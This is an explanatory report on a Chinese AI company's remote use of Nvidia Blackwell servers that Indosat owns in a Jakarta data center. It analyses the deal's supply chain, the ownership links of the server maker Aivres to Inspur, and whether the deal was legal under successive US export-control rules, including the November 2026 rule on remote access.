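# INF Tech's use of Nvidia Blackwell servers in an Indosat data center

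## What was the deal, and who took part in it?

INF Tech, an artificial intelligence company in Shanghai, has secured the use of about 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips that US export rules would have barred it from importing into China. The Indonesian telecom company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison bought the servers that hold the chips and put them in a data center in Jakarta. INF Tech accesses them remotely as Indosat's customer, without any chips going to China. The Wall Street Journal described the arrangement in a November 12, 2025 investigation, whose headline and date appear in Mayer Brown's *How a Chinese AI Company Worked Around U.S. Rules* (2025), a notice from the law firm of a lawyer the Journal quoted. Almost everything publicly known about the deal comes from that investigation, which relied in part on unnamed sources. Other outlets' summaries of it conflict on a few important points.

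### The chips, and how to use them from another country

Blackwell is a family of graphics processing units (GPUs) that Nvidia, the American chip designer, unveiled in March 2024. GPUs perform many simple calculations at the same time, and training or running a large AI model consists mostly of such calculations. According to TeleinfoToday's *IOH adopts Nvidia's new Blackwell platform to boost sovereign AI*, Nvidia promised at the launch that Blackwell could run language models with a trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) for as little as a twenty-fifth of the cost and energy that the previous generation needed. This is the vendor's best-case figure, but even a fraction of that gain lets a developer train a bigger model on the same budget or finish the same model sooner.

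A US export license is the government's permission for a particular sale abroad, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which goods need one. The United States has barred sales of the strongest American AI chips to China since October 2022. At first the ban covered only chips that exceeded limits on both computing power and the speed at which a chip exchanges data with other chips, and Nvidia designed the H800 for China to stay under the second limit. A year later the government extended the ban to any chip with too much computing power, as The Economist's *How China is still getting its hands on Nvidia's gear* recounts. The restrictions have since changed for some older chips. In January 2026 China approved imports of more than 400,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips for three of its largest technology companies, but the US ban on Blackwell exports to China stayed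 in place, The Decoder reported.

Remote access lets a company use a chip's computing power without having the chip. The customer sends its data and programs to a data center abroad, the servers there do the work, and the customer retrieves the result, which after a training run is a file containing the finished model. The data doesn't have to travel over a network. The Journal had earlier found Chinese companies moving their data out of China and back on hard drives in suitcases, according to Zero Hedge's *How China Grabbed Nvidia Racks Through Secret Jakarta Loophole*, a blog post that quotes the newspaper. The same passage mentions rented computing power in Australia and Malaysia. Two weeks after the INF Tech story, the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance, two of China's biggest technology companies, were training their newest language models in Southeast Asian data centers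 under lease agreements. People familiar with the operations told the paper that the practice had grown since April 2025, when Washington restricted the H20, an Nvidia chip made for China, according to VOI's *Chinese Tech Giants Divert AI Model Training Abroad To Access Nvidia Chips*. INF Tech was therefore doing on a small scale what much larger companies were doing. Its case is unusual because the Journal could name the companies at every step of the deal.

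### The chain of sale

Nvidia sold Blackwell chips to Aivres, a Silicon Valley company that builds AI servers. Aivres then sold 32 GB200 racks containing the chips to Indosat's cloud-computing division for about $100 million, or roughly $3.1 million per rack. A GB200 rack is a server cabinet that joins 72 Blackwell chips into one system. The largest models need these close connections because they do not fit on one chip, and chips that share a model have to exchange results constantly.

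Besides building and delivering the servers, Aivres found INF Tech as a customer for Indosat. INF Tech signed a contract with Indosat, which then went ahead with the purchase. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs* and Zero Hedge both take this order of events from the Journal, which relied on unnamed sources. If those sources are right, demand from a Chinese company was behind the sale from the start, and Aivres knew who would use the racks before it delivered them. Indosat avoided the usual risk of such a purchase, owning $100 million of fast-aging hardware with no tenant.

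The dates are less certain. Zero Hedge reports that the sale was negotiated in mid-2024, months after Nvidia unveiled Blackwell. By October 2025 the servers were in Jakarta, in a building that the Journal described as wedged between a private school and an upscale apartment complex. Tom's Hardware reports that they were installed by then, while Zero Hedge reports that Indosat was still setting them up, so it is unclear when INF Tech began using them.

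The Wall Street Journal passages that Zero Hedge reproduces place the chips inside the Indonesian data center in Jakarta. PC Gamer's *A Wall Street Journal investigation claims to have tracked how 2,300 Nvidia* wrongly describes the servers as "delivered to Chinese shores". Asia Times, in an article of September 2026, also describes the Journal as having reported a diversion of servers into China, which the passages rule out for the Jakarta servers. The Journal distinguishes carrying chips into China through middlemen from renting computing power abroad, and gives INF Tech as a case of the latter. Both methods let a Chinese company benefit from the chips, but a chip that enters China without a license is contraband, while lawyers who spoke to the Journal considered the Jakarta arrangement legal.

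Aivres bought the chips from Nvidia and sold the racks to Indosat, which owns them and runs the site where they stand. No company based in China bought any of the chips. INF Tech pays Indosat to use the machines, on terms that neither company has made public.

### INF Tech, Fudan University and Indosat

INF Tech develops AI for finance and health care. Its founder, Qi Yuan, is an American citizen born in China who also heads an AI institute at Fudan University in Shanghai. Before the Jakarta servers were running, the company planned to use them to train models for financial analysis and scientific research, including the search for new drugs. It is not known what, if anything, the company has trained on them since.

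Fudan's role is less clear. Tom's Hardware and Zero Hedge both report that representatives of the university took part in the negotiations between INF Tech and Indosat, while PC Gamer says they were representatives of Qi. A founder's representatives would be unremarkable at such talks, but the university's would suggest that Fudan had its own interest in the servers. The university version is probably correct, because two of the three summaries give it and Zero Hedge stays closest to the Journal's wording. Either way, INF Tech alone signed the contract, and nobody has shown that Fudan researchers have any right to use the chips.

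Indosat is a mobile and internet operator that also sells data center services. According to TechNode Global, its owner is Ooredoo Hutchison Asia, a joint venture that the Qatari group Ooredoo and a company of the Hong Kong conglomerate CK Hutchison have run since 2022. In February 2024, Indosat and its subsidiary Lintasarta joined Nvidia's program for cloud companies. They planned to place the equipment in data centers run by BDx Indonesia, which they partly own. The Jakarta Post's *Pioneer in Indonesia Indosat collaborates with NVIDIA for sovereign AI infrastructure* (2024) presented this as a step toward "sovereign AI", meaning AI capacity that a country hosts and controls itself. According to Nvidia, Lintasarta then built an AI cloud in less than three months for customers in energy, finance and health care. In March 2024, Indosat announced that it would add Blackwell chips, also for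 sovereign AI.

It is unclear whether the INF Tech racks belong to that program. If they do, a good part of Indonesia's sovereign computing power went to a foreign tenant. Serving a foreign customer can still be compatible with building sovereign capacity, because the customer's contract can pay for a data center that local companies will use later.

### Aivres and Inspur

Aivres is the most contested party because of its link to Inspur, a large Chinese server maker. In 2023 the US government put Inspur on its Entity List, saying the company had worked on supercomputers for the Chinese military. Companies need a license to sell controlled American goods to organizations on the list. Aivres itself was not on it.

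News reports differ on how much of Aivres Inspur owns. PC Gamer and Zero Hedge both cite the Journal as reporting that Inspur owns one third of Aivres's parent company, while Asia Times reports that Inspur owns 33 percent of Aivres itself. These stakes are equivalent only if the parent owns all of Aivres, and Aivres does not publish its ownership. The Journal also called the company that arranged the transaction a "subsidiary" of a blacklisted Chinese business. That word usually implies control, which a one-third share does not confer by itself.

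Some of the confusion comes from the corporate history, which Asia Times traced through filings by Inspur's Shenzhen-listed subsidiary. In August 2023, five months after the blacklisting, the subsidiary reported that it wholly owned an American distribution company called Aivres Systems, which an earlier filing had called Inspur Systems. Its April 2024 annual report no longer mentioned Aivres or any American operations. On this record, Aivres went from full to partial Inspur ownership within about two years, and the owners of the remaining two thirds are not publicly known. Some Chinese commentators have claimed that the state-owned China Greatwall Technology Group now controls Aivres entirely, but they cite no official announcement.

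A New York Times investigation in September 2026 gives further reason to doubt how separate Aivres was from Inspur. The paper found that after the blacklisting, the California business changed its name but kept its offices and staff, and continued to serve its Chinese parent's global business. Between April 2024 and February 2026 it exported at least $5.6 billion of advanced technology, including more than $3 billion of servers with Blackwell chips. Eastern Mirror's *How blacklisted Chinese firm gained access to America's latest AI chip tech*, which summarizes the investigation, adds that federal officials had begun to look into Aivres. Four officials said this on condition of anonymity, and it was unclear how far the inquiry had got. The exports went to Southeast Asia and served Chinese customers including ByteDance and Alibaba. If the Jakarta racks are part of the Blackwell total, they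 make up about a thirtieth of it, so INF Tech was a minor customer for Aivres.

### How large the cluster is

Thirty-two racks of 72 chips make 2,304 chips, which the press rounds to 2,300. US chip rules measure computing power in total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation, which is the number of binary digits each number takes up. Multiplying by bit length puts different kinds of arithmetic on one scale, since a chip can usually do about twice as many operations on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. Many AI chips can run faster by skipping some of the zeros in a calculation, and chip makers often advertise that higher speed, but TPP uses only the "dense" speed, which is the speed without skipping.

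Suppose that each chip in a GB200 rack performs about 5,000 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second. Its TPP is then 5,000 × 8 = 40,000, and the whole cluster comes to

2,304 × 40,000 ≈ 92 million TPP.

The figure per chip is an assumed round number. If it is up to 10% too high or too low, the total is between about 83 and 101 million.

INF Tech's cluster is substantial for a startup but small by industry standards. In March 2026, Reuters' *ByteDance Got Around Block on Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026) relayed a Journal report that ByteDance planned to use about 36,000 Blackwell chips in Malaysia, nearly 16 times as many as INF Tech has in Jakarta. Aivres was again the supplier, selling some 500 systems to Aolani Cloud, a Southeast Asian company. ByteDance was also in talks over more than 7,000 chips at a data center in Indonesia, The Decoder noted. The largest project in Indonesia is that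 of the Australian company Firmus, which plans to install 170,000 Nvidia chips on the island of Batam by 2028, according to The News International's *Nvidia partners with Firmus Technologies to power AI-infrastructure* (2026). That is more than 70 times the number in INF Tech's cluster.

The hardware in the ByteDance plan could cost more than $2.5 billion, or over $5 million per system, while Indosat paid $3.1 million per rack. The ByteDance figure may include equipment other than servers, so the difference does not show that Indosat got a bargain.

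### What the companies said, and what they have done since

INF Tech told the Journal that it does no research with military applications and complies with US export controls. Nobody has published evidence to the contrary, but nobody outside the deal has described a way to check these claims. The assurance about military research also doesn't cover what others might do with INF Tech's models.

Indosat's chief executive, Vikram Sinha, said that every foreign customer goes through the same regulation, whether it is from the United States or China. "If it clears all the regulations, we support it," he said. Aivres did not respond to the newspaper.

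Nvidia said that its compliance team evaluates and clears partners before they receive its products. It also praised the Trump administration and blamed Biden-era export controls for financial losses and for ground lost to foreign rivals. It did not say that it had examined INF Tech. Nvidia's direct customer was Aivres, and a check on partners can stop there without reaching INF Tech, the user of the chips, which was two contracts further along. *Nvidia builds a white list* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by July 2026 Nvidia had cut its list of Asian customers cleared to buy AI chips by more than half and toughened its vetting in Singapore, Malaysia and Japan.

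The episode does not seem to have harmed relations between Nvidia and Indosat. Both companies are part of a venture called Zankore, along with Ooredoo and Nokia (Fortune, *Qatar Ooredoo Nvidia Nokia unveil multi billion dollar AI compute platform*, 2026). In September 2026, Zankore obtained a loan of up to $3.1 billion from five banks to install Nvidia chips in Indonesia, and it aims for one gigawatt of capacity within three years (Dina, *Nvidia-backed Zankore raises a $3.1bn loan to buy Nvidia GPUs for Indonesia*, 2026). The full loan is about 31 times what Indosat paid for the racks that INF Tech uses.

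New server supplies have become uncertain. In late November 2026, the server makers Dell and Supermicro told buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand that they would not ship their orders. A new BIS rule on licenses for exporting advanced chips to Indonesia and four other countries had taken effect days earlier. The Financial Times reported the halt, citing three people familiar with the matter, and it was unclear whether it was temporary (Faisal, 2026, *Nvidia Halts AI Server Shipments to Four Southeast Asian Countries*). By then, the racks in Jakarta had been in the country for more than a year.

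## Was the deal legal under US rules when it was made?

Export-control lawyers told the Journal that the arrangement complied with US rules as they stood in November 2025, according to both PC Gamer and Tom's Hardware. Zero Hedge adds a condition: INF Tech must not use the chips to help China with military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. These summaries give the lawyers' conclusion without their reasoning, but the rules of the time suggest an argument with four premises:

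1. Sending advanced chips to Indonesia required no license that BIS was enforcing.
2. Indosat, INF Tech and Fudan University were not on the Entity List.
3. Renting out computing power is not an export.
4. Aivres exported the chips to Indosat, and not for a Chinese company.

If all four hold, nobody needed a license. The first three are fairly secure, but there is real doubt about the fourth because Indosat reportedly bought the racks only after INF Tech had signed a contract to use them.

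### Exporting to Indonesia

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which BIS writes and enforces, can require a license because of where goods are going, who will receive them or how the recipient will use them. In November 2023 BIS extended its destination-based license requirement for advanced chips, which had covered China and Macau, to several dozen other countries, but not to Indonesia. BIS added a license requirement for Indonesia and four other countries only in November 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

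The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, would have required a license for chips going almost anywhere. Companies generally had until May 15, 2025 to comply, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). On May 13, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. It is not public when Aivres shipped the racks, but BIS was not enforcing a license requirement for Indonesia as a destination at any time when they could have shipped.

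### The Entity List, and the position of Aivres

Indosat, INF Tech and Fudan University are not on the Entity List. BIS did list Shanghai Fudan Microelectronics, a chip company with roots in the university, in September 2025, but a listing does not apply to a company's shareholders. A listing would also matter less for a company that rents computing power, because the list restricts who may receive American goods and a renter receives none. Tom's Hardware notes a concern that blacklisted companies could gain access to Nvidia's newest hardware in this way.

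Aivres is a harder case because it has a Chinese part-owner. BIS blacklisted the parent company, Inspur Group, and two years later, in March 2025, added six of its subsidiaries. One of them, a company traded in Shenzhen, had once owned all of Aivres, but BIS did not add Aivres itself. For most of the period in question, the restrictions on a blacklisted company did not extend to subsidiaries that were not on the list themselves.

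On September 29, 2025, BIS extended the Entity List to any company in which listed entities together hold at least 50 percent. It suspended this "affiliates rule" for one year from November 10, 2025, as part of a trade truce with China. Even when the rule applies, a one-third stake in Aivres is below the threshold, so the rule would cover Aivres only if other listed companies held enough of the undisclosed remainder. The list also restricts recipients of goods, and Aivres was the sender in the sale to Indosat.

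The purchase from Nvidia raises a separate question because Aivres was the recipient. If Nvidia handed over the chips inside the United States, there was no export, and none of these rules applied. The place of delivery is not publicly known, but companies in Taiwan make Nvidia's chips, and server makers often assemble racks outside the United States. A handover abroad would have needed a license if the "ultimate parent" of Aivres had its headquarters in China. It is unclear whether a one-third owner can be an ultimate parent. When BIS introduced the test in 2023, it asked for public comments on how to define companies by headquarters.

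### Renting out computing power

The third premise rests on BIS's own interpretation of its rules. In a January 2009 advisory opinion, the agency concluded that providing computing capacity over a network is not subject to the EAR, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The reasoning is that an export involves sending someone a good, a program or technical knowledge, while a data center's customer receives only results. The law firm concludes that before November 2026 US export controls did not stop data centers from serving customers in places where the hardware itself could not be sent without a license.

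There was an exception for military uses, which explains the condition in Zero Hedge's account. In a policy statement on May 13, 2025, the day it dropped the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS warned that a supplier may need a license if it knows that a foreign cloud provider will use advanced chips to train AI models for a company headquartered in China, and that the models will serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The warning also covered chips that a provider already had and Americans who knowingly support such training, wherever they live. INF Tech's founder is an American citizen, so the restriction on Americans would apply to him personally.

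Based on what is publicly known, the exception did not apply, because INF Tech had civilian plans and denied doing military research. The exception still matters to the argument because in May 2025 BIS specified when training a model for a Chinese company could require a license, and it did not include ordinary commercial training.

### For whom did Aivres export the chips?

The 2009 opinion covers Indosat's service to INF Tech but does not settle whether Aivres needed a license to send the racks to Jakarta. That shipment was an export, and since November 17, 2023, exporters of advanced chips have had to consider the receiving company's nationality as well as its location.

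Under the headquarters rule, an exporter needs a license if it knows that advanced chips are for a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule applies wherever the chips are going. The original wording, in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), covers chips "destined for any entity" of this kind. "Knowledge" in the EAR includes awareness of a high probability, so an exporter can't avoid the rule by declining to ask.

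INF Tech, a Shanghai company, clearly meets the description. Aivres reportedly introduced INF Tech to Indosat, so Aivres could hardly claim it didn't know who would use the racks. The deal's legality therefore depends only on whether racks that Indosat bought, owns and operates were "destined for" its customer, INF Tech.

In everyday English, the servers were arguably for INF Tech, just as a piano is for a particular customer if the shop orders it only after that customer has agreed to take it. The rule's purpose supports this reading. BIS wrote in 2023 that it wanted to keep Chinese companies from "setting up cloud or data servers in other countries" to continue training their AI models. INF Tech planned to train models on servers in another country, and the result for US security is much the same whether it owns those servers or rents them.

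But the same passage also supports the opposite reading. BIS's example of a target was a cloud provider located outside China but headquartered there, meaning a company that would itself receive the chips. Indosat is an Indonesian operator. Its link to CK Hutchison could matter, since US export controls treat Hong Kong as part of China, but CK Hutchison shares ownership of Indosat with Ooredoo, and none of the lawyers is reported to have suggested that Indosat's ultimate parent is Chinese.

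In the same document, BIS asked the public what further rules might be needed for customers who develop large AI models on rented infrastructure. BIS would have had less reason to ask if it thought it had just prohibited such rentals to Chinese companies. Baker McKenzie (2023) told clients that cloud access was among the topics the new rules had not fully addressed.

A related provision, a "foreign direct product" rule, gives more detail about what BIS meant. It brings advanced chips made abroad under the EAR if they depend on American technology and are "to or for" Chinese-headquartered companies. BIS explained that the rule applies when such a company is a party to the transaction, for example as a purchaser, a consignee (the person to whom goods are delivered) or an end user. BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* kept this explanation. INF Tech bought no chips and took no delivery, so it would have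 to be an end user for the rule to apply. The EAR define an end user as the person abroad who "receives and ultimately uses" the exported items, and INF Tech uses the racks but never received them.

In a January 2026 rule, BIS told companies applying for certain chip licenses to list "remote end users" headquartered in China as a separate category. This suggests that an ordinary end user is someone who has the hardware. It's weak evidence about an earlier sale, though, because BIS may simply have wanted to remove any doubt that remote users were covered.

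The narrow reading seems better for ordinary cloud services, where a provider buys chips for its business and sells time on them to any customer. It fits the Jakarta racks less well, though much depends on a contract that nobody has published. If INF Tech administers all 32 racks itself and has exclusive use of them for most of their working life, Indosat's role is close to housing equipment that it owns only on paper. If Indosat runs the machines, can move INF Tech to other hardware and sells the spare capacity, it bought the racks for its own business, expecting INF Tech to be a large first customer. The order of events that the Journal's sources describe is compatible with both arrangements, since data center operators commonly look for an anchor tenant before they buy.

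The lawyers had good grounds for calling the deal legal, but a cautious exporter would have first asked BIS for an advisory opinion or applied for a license. There is no public sign that Aivres did either.

### The guidance of May 2026

Even a company that accepted the broad reading might have thought in late 2025 that the headquarters rule no longer applied. The January 2025 rule had moved the headquarters requirement for the most powerful chips to another section of the EAR, making it part of the new worldwide license system. When BIS announced that it would not enforce the new system, exporters could not be sure whether the older requirement had been suspended too, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

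On May 31, 2026, BIS stated in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* that the requirement still applied and that its non-enforcement policy had never covered chips for Chinese-headquartered companies. The policy suspended only the requirements that the AI Diffusion Rule had added.

Freifeld (2026), in *US to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms outside China*, reported for Reuters that the Commerce Department was closing a year-old "potential loophole" it had created. Trump officials disputed that there had been a gap, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026). The officials have the stronger legal argument, since BIS had announced that it would not enforce the "new" requirements, and the headquarters rule predated them by more than a year. But a requirement that the regulator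 leaves in doubt for a year is a poor basis for punishing people who misread it. Greenberg Traurig's *'Enforcement Pause' Has Limits* (2026) acknowledges that the industry-wide confusion could have led companies to break the rules inadvertently.

This confusion arose only in May 2025, so it can't excuse Aivres if the racks shipped before then. Aivres and Indosat reportedly negotiated the sale in mid-2024, when the headquarters rule was clearly in force.

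The guidance doesn't make clear what "for" means. BIS refers in the opening sentence to exports "to" Chinese-headquartered entities and later to items "for" them. Greenberg Traurig reads the guidance as requiring exporters to check where the end user is headquartered, not just the immediate customer. That reading seems to cover INF Tech, but the firm's examples concern companies that receive chips in a third country. The guidance doesn't mention customers who use chips remotely.

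BIS included a concession for data centers in the guidance. Until further notice, "bona fide" operators who otherwise comply with the EAR need not stop using, storing, servicing or disposing of their chips because of the guidance. The EAR forbid anyone to use or service goods they know were exported illegally, so without the concession, an operator that learned its chips had needed a license might have had to switch them off. Indosat could therefore probably keep its racks running even if Aivres should have had a license. The concession does not excuse the exporter, and BIS ended the guidance by pointing readers to its procedure for voluntarily disclosing violations.

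### Would the AI Diffusion Rule have stopped the deal?

PC Gamer connects the deal to the administration's decision not to enforce an earlier rule, which left companies to do their own checks on customers. The AI Diffusion Rule would probably have prevented the deal if the servers were shipped after May 15, 2025, though not because of its national quotas, the rule's best-known feature.

The rule gave most countries, including Indonesia, an allocation of 790 million TPP for 2025 through 2027. The Jakarta cluster comes to roughly 92 million, so it would have used

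92 ÷ 790 ≈ 12%

of Indonesia's total. That is a large share for one customer, but well within the limit. Smaller orders could go ahead without a license, up to 26.9 million TPP per recipient per year. The Jakarta order was more than three times that size, so Aivres would have had to apply.

The license application would have made the difference. BIS kept a presumption of denial for chips going to Chinese-headquartered companies, regardless of how much of a country's allocation was left. Aivres could still have argued that Indosat was the only recipient, but it would have had to make that argument to licensing officials before the sale. The officials could have asked who was going to use the racks, then refused the license or granted it on condition that Indosat not serve INF Tech.

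The rule would also have required a license to send an unpublished AI model to China if training it had taken more than 10^26 operations, even if the training took place abroad on American chips. INF Tech would have had difficulty reaching that threshold. If its chips average 40 percent of the 8-bit speed assumed in the TPP estimate, the cluster performs about 4.6 × 10^18 operations per second and would need about 250 days of continuous work on a single model to cross it. The specialized models INF Tech has described would probably take far fewer operations to train.

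The rule would not have affected the export if the racks left before May 15, 2025. Shipments already on their way that day could have continued under a saving clause if they were delivered by June 16 (BIS, 2025).

### What BIS now says about earlier deployments

On November 16, 2026, BIS released a rule that directly addresses remote access, and its explanation of the rule has reopened the argument over whether earlier deals were legal. Morrison Foerster warns that the agency makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of older data centers that gave Chinese-headquartered companies remote access.

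In the preamble to *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), BIS calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls" and explains that exporters already need a license to send advanced chips anywhere "for" companies headquartered in China. Read broadly, this means that a supplier who knew it was equipping a data center for a particular Chinese customer needed a license before the new rule. The new rule would then add cases in which the provider finds its Chinese customer later or serves many Chinese customers from a common pool of chips. INF Tech signed before the server purchase, so on this reading the Jakarta deal would fall under the old requirement.

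On the narrower reading, the word "extension" means that the rule covers something the existing controls did not. In its press release, BIS (2026) described the rule as bringing remote access into line with "existing controls on the physical shipment" of American technology, which would be an odd description if those controls already covered a data center's customers. The agency's treatment of existing providers also fits this reading. Those already serving Chinese companies on a large scale have 90 days to get a license or "face future export restrictions". These restrictions would limit what the providers can buy in the future, and the deadline would be strangely generous if BIS thought the services had been illegal from the start.

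Still, the deadline applies to data centers, and an agency can be lenient with them while pursuing their suppliers. A preamble written in 2026 also can't change what the 2023 rule required, although a court might give some weight to the agency's account of its own regulation. The text and history of the older rule favor the narrow reading. The best argument for treating this deal as an exception is that Aivres found the customer.

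No enforcement action against Nvidia, Aivres, Indosat or INF Tech over the Jakarta racks is publicly known. The federal inquiry into Aivres that the New York Times reported in September 2026 concerns a much larger volume of exports, and officials have not said whether it includes this sale. BIS generally has five years to bring a civil case, so it could bring one over a 2025 shipment as late as 2030. The maximum civil fine is twice the value of the transaction or a fixed sum of several hundred thousand dollars, whichever is greater, so for racks that cost about $100 million it would be about $200 million.

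## What does the November 2026 rule on remote access change for this deal?

Because BIS did not treat renting out computing power as an export, members of Congress tried to amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the export controls. The Remote Access Security Act, sponsored by the New York Republican Mike Lawler, would let the Commerce Department require licenses for remote access as it does for shipments. It targets foreign users who reach a controlled item over a network from another location. An earlier version passed the House of Representatives in September 2024 but lapsed when that Congress ended. The House passed the current bill on January 12, 2026, by 369 votes to 22. It will also lapse unless the Senate approves it and the president signs it before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

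BIS has meanwhile written a remote access rule under its existing powers. The bill would let the government license the service that Indosat sells, while the rule requires a license to send chips to a data center that will rent a lot of computing power to Chinese companies. The lawyers' alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* concludes that BIS has narrowed its old position on cloud computing but not entirely abandoned it. The rule's focus on shipments matters for INF Tech because the chips it uses are already in Jakarta, and the service can continue without sending them anywhere.

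### Origin and dates

Before the rule came out, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that the department was completing it, citing two people familiar with the process. In its press release, BIS credited the National Security Council, which is the president's security policy staff, and the Treasury Department with ordering and drafting the rule. This attribution is unusual because export licensing is BIS's own field.

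The press release is dated November 15, 2026. BIS filed the rule for public inspection the next day, and it took effect on November 19. The rule came days after Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive amid scrutiny of his ties to a former employee of the Singapore data center company Megaspeed; Nvidia's board reinstated him on November 23, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026).

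An "interim final" rule applies immediately, while the public can still comment on it. The comment period runs until January 19, 2027, so BIS could still change details such as the computing threshold and how it adds up computing power across sites. Morrison Foerster advises companies to consider commenting on both.

The rule uses the term "Super Intelligence (SI)" where most people would write AI. BIS explains in a footnote that it made the change because of an executive order, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*. The new term doesn't limit the rule to future, more powerful systems.

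### The data center control

The new § 744.24 of the EAR requires a license to export advanced chips, or to pass them on abroad, when the sender knows they will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing power to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another Country Group D:5 country. This applies wherever the data center is, and whether the customer gets access directly or through a reseller. BIS is concerned with both training and running models, so a customer can't avoid the rule by training elsewhere and using the rented chips only to answer queries.

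Under the older rules, the main doubt about the Jakarta deal's legality was whether the racks were "destined for" INF Tech. The November 2026 rule removes that doubt because § 744.24 depends on whom the data center will serve and whether the exporter knows it, regardless of who receives or owns the racks. Aivres introduced the customer itself, so it would plainly need a license to arrange the same sale today.

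"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total, whether in one data center or across several "linked" ones. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centers as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. If they were not counted together, an operator could keep each one below the limit and let the customer use them all as one system.

BIS also requires a license if a data center begins providing significant computing power to a Chinese company after its chips have arrived. The data center's owner, its operator or whoever else makes the transfer must obtain the license. The legal basis seems to be the EAR's definition of an in-country transfer, which includes a change in an item's end use as well as its movement to a new user. The requirement applies even to a company that took no part in the original export, so it would still apply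 if the servers were sold.

According to Morrison Foerster, companies that pass on chips for a prohibited use also can't rely on the EAR's *de minimis* provisions, even if the chips have been built into a foreign-made server. These provisions can place a foreign-made product outside US jurisdiction if controlled American parts make up only a small share of its value.

BIS will review license applications case by case, with no announced presumption for or against approval. As written, this policy is more lenient than the AI Diffusion Rule's presumption of denial.

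The control has an exception for "commercial recommender systems", such as those that choose products for an online shopper or posts for a social media user. Companies like ByteDance and Alibaba could benefit, since recommendation is a large part of their business. INF Tech's announced uses, financial analysis and scientific research, do not qualify. A data center operator relying on the exception also needs to know what its customer is running, and cloud providers often don't know this.

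### The 32 racks and the threshold

At the assumed 40,000 TPP per chip, the threshold comes to

12,000,000 ÷ 40,000 = 300 chips,

or just over four GB200 racks. INF Tech's 2,304 chips total about 92 million TPP, more than seven times the limit. This conclusion does not depend on the exact figure for each chip. The cluster would fall below the threshold only if a Blackwell chip were rated at less than about 5,200 TPP, and Nvidia's H100, from the generation before Blackwell, is already at roughly 16,000.

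The threshold is low compared with the computing power needed to train a leading model. A training run of 10^26 operations would occupy INF Tech's full cluster for about 250 days and would take a customer with exactly 12 million TPP more than five years.

Indosat could try to keep INF Tech as a customer by providing fewer racks. Four racks hold 288 chips, totaling 11.5 million TPP. This is under the limit, but the total would exceed it if each chip's rating were 5 percent higher than assumed. Three racks would be safely under the limit, provided that Indosat's other Chinese customers do not count toward the same total. Whether they count is somewhat unclear, because the threshold is an "aggregate" and descriptions of the rule differ. BIS refers to computing power provided to "an entity", while Morrison Foerster refers to customers in the plural.

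In theory, Indosat could also spread the 32 racks over eight sites with four racks each. The sites could not work as a single system, or they would count as linked data centers. INF Tech could train or adapt a modest model at each site, but it could not use all 2,304 chips on one model. BIS might also see the arrangement as evasion.

### The February deadline

BIS gives existing data centers 90 days from November 19, 2026, to obtain a license. If INF Tech is still using the racks, Indosat's deadline is about February 17, 2027.

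The obligation falls on Indosat, as owner and operator. INF Tech doesn't have to apply for anything, although Indosat would probably need its help to explain who controls INF Tech and what it does with the chips. Aivres would need a license for further exports to such a data center, but the deadline for existing services doesn't apply to suppliers.

Indosat must obtain the license, not just apply for it, before the 90-day period ends. The EAR give the government up to 90 days to decide an ordinary application or refer it to the president, so even an application made on the first day could take the whole period. License applications are generally confidential under US law, so Indosat may have applied for a license, or even received one, without the public knowing.

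Whether Indosat qualifies for the 90 days also depends on when INF Tech began using the racks, which is unclear. If INF Tech had not started by November 2026, starting now would be a new use and would require a license beforehand. Such a delay seems unlikely, because the racks reached Jakarta more than a year ago.

An existing data center that misses the deadline must stop the service or "face future export restrictions". BIS probably chose this threat because it can control what Indosat buys next more easily than INF Tech's existing use of the racks. When INF Tech keeps using the same racks in the same way, nobody exports a chip or changes its use, so it is hard to identify a transaction that needed a license.

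BIS could require a license for every advanced chip sent to Indosat and then deny the applications. A harsher option would be to add Indosat to the Entity List. In its summary of the rule, BIS raises the possibility of Entity List designations and temporary export prohibitions for foreign parties involved in evasion. A listing usually covers everything subject to the EAR, not just AI chips, so it could cut off network equipment and software that Indosat needs for its main business as a mobile operator.

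Even without a penalty, the existing racks would become harder to maintain. A replacement chip sent from abroad is a new export, so a supplier that knows the racks serve INF Tech would need a license to send one. Section 744.24 also covers software and technology associated with the controlled chips, which could affect some updates and technical support. The servers would keep working after February 17, but INF Tech could gradually lose capacity as chips fail.

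Indosat's sensible choices are to obtain a license, cut the service below the threshold or find other tenants. It has not announced which it will choose. Its contract with INF Tech is private, so outsiders can't tell whether a change in US law would let Indosat end the service without paying compensation.

### New chips for Indonesia

The same rule also now requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, even if no Chinese customer is involved. BIS chose these countries because it sees a higher-than-normal risk that chips sent there will be diverted, and the commerce secretary can add others. Indosat's supplier would therefore need a license even for servers meant only for Indonesian hospitals or banks.

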